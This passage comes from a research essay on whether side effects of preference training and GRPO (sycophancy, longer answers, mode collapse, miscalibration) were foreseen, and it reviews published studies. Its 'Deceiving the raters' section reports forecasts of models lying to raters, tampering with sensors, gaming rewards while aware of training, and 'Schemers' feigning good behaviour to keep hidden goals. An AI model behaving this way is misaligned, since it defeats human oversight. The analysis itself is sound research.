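| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training had no effect on sycophancy in SmolLM3 and a noticeable effect in Tülu 3. The largest late increase was in Olmo 3, during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. On a different test, which measured whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic.

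Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence against treating flattery as mainly a product of preference training, but it isn't decisive for the early chatbots. Preference training for these models used direct methods with no separate reward model, and the largest model had only eight billion parameters. The supervised data may also contain answers from assistants that had already gone through preference training, in which case flattery learned from raters would appear to come from supervised training.

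### Deceiving the raters

Cotra also predicted that a Sycophant might lie, hide bad news, or tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to check its work. If people noticed and disapproved, the model might become honest or just get better at hiding what it did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* forecasts that advanced systems trained with RLHF will game the reward while understanding that they are models in training. The paper was later revised, so its current wording may be newer than September 2022.

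These forecasts include an effect and a direction, but they are about systems much more capable than the first ChatGPT, so we can use the early chatbots only to check whether the conditions for deception existed.

Some of the other expected failures did occur. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. They also report that RLHF models can sound confident when they are wrong, which may lead raters to score them higher. Raters who can't check an answer will sometimes reward a convincing mistake, and a model can learn to produce such mistakes without any plan to deceive.

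Cotra's other dangerous type, the "Schemer", is even harder to test for. A Schemer has a goal of its own and behaves well during training so that nobody changes that goal. In training it would act exactly like an honest model, so good behaviour there doesn't count against the forecast. Testing the forecast requires another method, such as examining what goes on inside the model.

### Stock phrases and "I am a language model"

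Some effects have no known forecast. For example, OpenAI said in ChatGPT's launch post that the model overused certain phrases, such as restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.

In hindsight, parts of it follow from earlier work. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to be honest about its own abilities and not, for example, imply that it could book a flight. If developers reward such honesty, statements about being an AI should become more common, and the sharpening effect of reinforcement learning should favour one phrasing. But we couldn't have predicted from this which phrasing it would be or how often users would see it.

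Ouyang and colleagues had already published an example of another stock phrase. When they asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its reply was that there was no clear answer and that it was "ultimately up to each individual to decide". Eight months later, janus found almost the same ending in text-davinci-002's reply about whether bugs are real.

Ouyang and colleagues printed the socks answer to show that the model would accept a false premise. They didn't comment on its wording, and had no reason to when they had only one such answer in front of them, but ChatGPT's users soon saw many like it.

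### Good foresight or many guesses?

Five forecasts have a result so far: the first four in the table, and Korbak and colleagues' expectation that the KL penalty would keep outputs varied, which failed. The forecast of unhelpful caution came true, and those of an alignment tax and flattery came true in part. Counting the partial successes, three of the five were right, and guessing each by coin flip would do at least that well half the time. Without the partial successes, only one was right, and coin flips would do at least that well 97% of the time.

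The calculation shows that five cases are too few to demonstrate skill. Coin flips aren't a fair comparison, though, because some of these failures were less likely than others to happen by chance.

The reasons researchers gave are better evidence than the count. Bai and colleagues had measured a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and Cotra explained how fallible evaluators could reward the wrong behaviour. These sources were sometimes vague about what users would encounter, but none of them listed many disasters in the hope that one would occur.

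The warnings may also have changed the outcomes. OpenAI's researchers saw gibberish in 2019 and used a penalty that discouraged it, and in 2022 they measured the alignment tax and removed most of it. It is therefore a little unfair to count the gibberish warning as a failed forecast. Both problems were easy to spot, gibberish by reading a few samples and the alignment tax by running standard tests. The failures that reached users, such as hedging and flattery, were harder to spot because raters often liked them.

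This sample isn't random either. People still read these papers partly because their subjects turned out to matter, and a forgotten paper whose forecasts were wrong would be missing from the table. Expectations inside companies are missing too. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that little public work had set them out systematically. Some of those teams may have predicted more than they published, and they may also have been wrong more often than outsiders can tell.

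## Once the effects had names, were they foreseen in later methods?

By the spring of 2023, anyone designing a new training method could have read about all three side effects. OpenAI had called ChatGPT verbose on the day of its release, janus had popularised the phrase "mode collapse", and the GPT-4 report contained the calibration plots. Two later methods that spread widely, direct preference optimisation (DPO) from May 2023 and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) from February 2024, therefore test whether naming an effect helps people foresee it. If it does, the researchers who introduced these methods should have warned of the effects, or others should have reported them quickly.

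### What the inventors of DPO expected

DPO, which the developers of Olmo 3 also used, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It turns the formula for the optimal policy around, so that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the starting model did, and then applies the usual reward-model loss to that score:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β · log[π(other)/π₀(other)] )

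Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to reach the same optimum as RLHF with a simpler method. Anything researchers could derive from that optimum in 2022 therefore also applied to DPO from the start.

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues considered length only in their evaluation. They used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they switched to a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. OpenAI's researchers had similarly corrected their comparisons for length in 2020. Rafailov and colleagues didn't warn that DPO itself might make answers longer. They gave at most a general warning, asking how over-optimisation would show up in DPO and whether a slight decline in one of their own performance curves was a case of it.

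"Direct Preference Optimization" says that the KL constraint maintains diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". It names mode collapse, but treats it as a problem the constraint already solves. The main text doesn't discuss whether the trained model's probabilities stay calibrated.

### Ten months to notice the length

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, March 2024) reported that DPO exploits length. Three of its four authors had also co-written the DPO paper. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those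 in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

Under RLHF, a mild preference for longer answers could make a model's answers much longer. Suppose answer lengths followed a normal distribution with the dialogue data's standard deviation of about 74 tokens, and the KL penalty coefficient β were 0.1. If raters preferred an answer that was 100 tokens longer just 54% of the time, the average length would rise by 80 tokens.

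Park and colleagues then examined the score that DPO implicitly assigns to answers. Length explained 30–46% of the variation in the score on answers that the trained model wrote itself. The score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The dependence on length surprised them because researchers had blamed the same problem in RLHF on scoring new answers during training, which DPO never does.

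The original DPO experiments may already have shown the length increase. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that DPO reached its best performance quickly. Park and colleagues repeated the dialogue training and found that within the first tenth of a pass through the data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and the win rate had peaked. They think the win rate probably peaked so early because the model exploited length and GPT-4 rewarded it. If so, a plot of answer length would have revealed the effect in May 2023.

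Their remedy subtracts α points of reward per token. In the DPO loss, this attributes part of a longer answer's win to its length. With α at 0.01, a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a one-point margin that the model doesn't have to learn. At the start of training, such a pair counts a little over a third as much as one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter. Among models whose answers had similar average lengths, those trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 was again the judge, and the researchers tested only one size of model.

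In September 2024, sixteen months after DPO appeared, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* identified another cause of verbosity in DPO's formula itself. DPO's score for an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if training makes every token 1% more likely, the score of a 200-token answer rises twice as much as that of a 100-token answer. A modified version of DPO made outputs 10–40% shorter and still performed better than existing methods.

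### One short and one long wrong answer

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (64 in the paper). Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then pushes the probability of every token in the answer up or down by the advantage divided by the number of tokens.

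That last division makes wrong answers longer. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, two right and two wrong, and earns one point for each right answer. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Length of the wrong answer | Total push | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

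When training divides an answer's reward or penalty by its length, each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the penalty of each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. This discourages stopping at the hundredth token ten times as strongly as continuing, so a model that can't solve the problem learns to keep writing. For right answers, the same division favours brevity because shorter answers get more reward per token. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states that training only on right answers should therefore shorten responses, and training only on wrong ones should lengthen them.

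*DeepSeekMath* introduces the division in its method section without discussing its effect on length. Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this effect thirteen months later, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025). Well before that, people had seen responses grow steadily longer as DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning directly on a base model. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning advanced skills such as checking its own work.

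Liu and colleagues doubted that reading. They ran the base model behind R1-Zero on 500 maths problems and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it corrected itself. They concluded that some of the growth in length may be an artefact of the division.

Knowing about verbosity could even have misled people here. Everything published about length bias up to 2023 blamed human raters and the reward models that copied them. In this kind of training, a program checks the answer instead of a human rater, so people could reasonably have expected the problem to go away. Instead, GRPO's averaging brought it back. Singhal and colleagues had rightly objected to blaming the algorithm for longer outputs in RLHF, but that explanation turned out to be at least partly right for GRPO.

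The flaw was also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, and were surprised to find that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although the standard objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

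Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting longer and maintained the model's reasoning performance. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from the same change and did not determine why. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues promised only a reduction in wasted tokens, not an increase in right answers.

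Wrong answers can also be long simply because hard problems take more work. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of averaging on one small base model, and GRPO's was among those with an especially large length gap between wrong and right answers. By then the flaw was common knowledge among practitioners. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends the correction to anyone whose responses keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

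### Astrid

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, January 2025) gave a clear account of variety under DPO. It reported that a Llama 3.1 chat model, asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Raising the temperature sharply lowered the quality of the replies.

They then trained this model further with DPO, using correctly formatted replies as preferred answers and badly formatted ones as rejected answers. The names in the replies didn't affect which was preferred, yet DPO still tended to narrow the range of names. The narrowing was stronger when the model kept generating its own training data, because the less varied replies from each round were used to train it in the next. Lanchantin and colleagues note that others had already reported diversity collapse under DPO, so twenty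 months is an upper limit on the delay.

They attributed the collapse to the effect of a low β in the formula for the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues had included the same formula in the DPO paper, one section after stating that the penalty prevents mode collapse. A reader could therefore have used the formula to question that claim.

The remedy is to sample many replies and train the model on pairs in which the preferred answer is the rarest good reply and the rejected answer is the most common bad one. Compared with DPO on the model's own fresh replies, this raised the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 45.6% and improved quality.

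### More right answers on one try, fewer over many

GRPO is mainly used in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers in these fields measure variety by coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right (usually written pass@k). *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern in which reinforcement learning raises accuracy on a single attempt, but its advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and the trained model can end up with lower coverage than the base model. The paper cites several earlier reports of this narrowing, including one by Yue and colleagues from the same year.

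An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose method A solves 90% of problems, method B solves the other 10%, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. The base model uses A 80% of the time. Training rewards A more often than B, so the trained model uses A 99% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's coverage | Trained model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 89% |
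| 4 | 96% | 90% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 91% |

A user is better off with the trained model if they ask once, but with the base model if they can check sixteen attempts. As in the tea and coffee example, this happens even though nothing is wrong with the reward.

Developers of reasoning models often removed the KL penalty, the one term that opposed this. Liu and colleagues set its weight, β, to zero throughout their paper. They argued that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers stays accurate wherever the policy moves, so the penalty only uses up memory and computing time. They cited the 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues in support. But that study also gave a second reason for the penalty, which was to stop the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and that reason still applies when the checker is accurate. Setting β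 to zero creates the situation that Korbak and colleagues analysed in May 2022.

### Did the newer theory go beyond 2022?

Gai and colleagues say they are the first to explain the collapse rigorously in a simple formal setting. They identify two biases. One, which they call reinforcement bias, is that a right answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. If two right answers start at 40% and 4%, and training doubles both, the first gains 40 percentage points and the second only 4. This bias follows directly from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019. It also doesn't narrow the mix of right answers, since their ratio is still ten to one, and Gai and colleagues' measure of diversity depends only on that mix.

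Their other bias causes the narrowing, because a model learns only from the answers it happens to sample. In 16 attempts, it will find a solution with a probability of 10% about 81% of the time, but one with a probability of 1% only about 15% of the time. A correct answer that is never sampled gets no reward and loses probability to the correct answers that were. Choshen and colleagues had seen something similar in their 2019 simulations.

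Neither bias explains how coverage can fall below the base model's. In the paper's setting, each question has its own optimum, and if the checker is accurate, training never lowers the total probability of right answers. The trained model's coverage therefore can't be lower than the base model's, however many attempts are allowed. For coverage to fall, training on one question has to change the network's answers to others, as with methods A and B.

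Gai and colleagues' more useful contribution is practical advice on entropy, since researchers had disagreed about whether to raise or lower the entropy of a model's answers during training. They found that raising it helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on a set of maths problems with few. Their method therefore boosts unlikely answers only when those answers are correct, which resembles the correction GX-Chen et al. proposed. They report gains both on single attempts and in coverage, of up to 6.7% on a set of competition problems.

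Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, add something that the 2022 argument lacked. Korbak and colleagues described the end of training, where a policy may split its probability evenly among equally good answers. Sinha and colleagues describe the path. With p for an answer's probability and a for its advantage over the current average, they show that under idealised training:

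rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the other 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives 0.16 and 0.08, so the gap between them widens in favour of the more likely answer, even though both are equally good. The policy therefore drifts towards one answer when it could have kept both.

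They call the collapse inevitable. That is too strong for training with a KL penalty, where the optimum keeps the two answers at a fixed ratio. The drift also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because a right answer is then hardly better than the average. To counter the collapse, they divide each answer's reward by how often that answer occurs in the group, so rare successes earn more. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO sent most attempts to one of them, while the corrected version reached them all and came about nine times closer to the intended distribution. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller.

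The direction of the effect was known in 2022, and in 2016 for training without a penalty. The later papers mostly add explanations of how collapse proceeds and ways to prevent it.

### Calibration after the new methods

The loss of calibration could also have been derived when each method appeared. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, the starting model considers both equally likely, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is lowest when the answers' scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Since the score is β times a log-probability ratio, the odds have to change by a factor of exp(8.47), or about 4,800. The trained model then gives the preferred answer 99.98% of the probability shared by the two, although only 70% of raters prefer it. GRPO on checkable answers gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which also favours certainty.

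Published measurements agree, although most cover the whole of post-training rather than one method. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, tested three recent chat models on multiple-choice questions. They also fitted a single temperature for each model, using its base version as a guide instead of questions with known answers.

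| Model | ECE as released | ECE after fitting one temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 5.2% |

Three years after OpenAI's plots, the calibration loss was still large, and adjusting the temperature, which Anthropic had tried in 2022, still removed most of it. Luo and colleagues also found that when a chat model and its base version chose the same answer, their layers reached it in much the same way, and only the final confidence was inflated. Temperature adjustment corrects this kind of error well. The two models' processing diverged abruptly at a middle layer when they chose different answers.

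A developer can also put a scoring rule into the reward, as the 2024 work on linguistic calibration did, and a checkable answer makes this easy because the program supplies the outcome. One detail matters, though. The squared-error reward described earlier for stated confidence has a loophole, since a model can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the full point. Counting correctness as well closes it:

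| What the model does | 1 − squared error | Correctness − squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer (right 70% of the time), states 70% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gives its best answer, states 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gives a wrong answer on purpose, states 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the combined reward, a model that states its confidence accurately receives p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence in it accurately. Such a reward doesn't repair the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, because giving the most likely answer every time still maximizes the reward.

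In September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argued that the problem persists because training improves what developers measure, and they seldom measure calibration. Its two authors checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. All nine give results on dozens of tests, but none includes calibration. The GPT-4 report included it in 2023, but later releases didn't. The authors point out that measuring calibration takes only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong verdict for each question, which most existing tests already provide.

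The review is presented as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Companies may also measure calibration without publishing the results. Measuring a loss doesn't ensure that a company will fix it, since OpenAI measured the loss in GPT-4 and released the model anyway. But the explanation fits the contrast with length, which users see in every chat and companies pay for in computing costs.

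### How long did it take?

OpenAI first applied RLHF to text in 2019, which gives a baseline for the later delays.

| Effect | After RLHF on text | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | About 1 year | 10 months | 13 months |
| Less varied answers | About 4 years, until a controlled comparison | At most 20 months | At most 21 months |

Having a name for the length effect made almost no difference to how soon researchers reported it. They took about a year each time, although by 2023 they knew what to look for and could have found it by counting tokens. Three of the people who reported it for DPO had invented the method, so the delay wasn't because the right people hadn't heard about the effect.

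Researchers did pay attention to variety sooner, but having a name for the effect can't be the only reason. Far more people were studying language models in 2024 than in 2019, and public models and data let them run such tests themselves. Calibration isn't in the table because most of the measurements don't separate the effects of DPO or GRPO from those of other training stages.

Having names for the effects helped researchers diagnose them more than foresee them. Once Park and colleagues looked at length under DPO, they could borrow tests and remedies from earlier work on RLHF, and they included a correction in the same paper. Before anyone looked, the names sometimes falsely reassured researchers, because "mode collapse" came with the belief that a KL penalty prevents it, and "length bias" with the belief that raters cause it. Researchers didn't call longer reasoning "length bias" for over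 a year, because it looked like progress.
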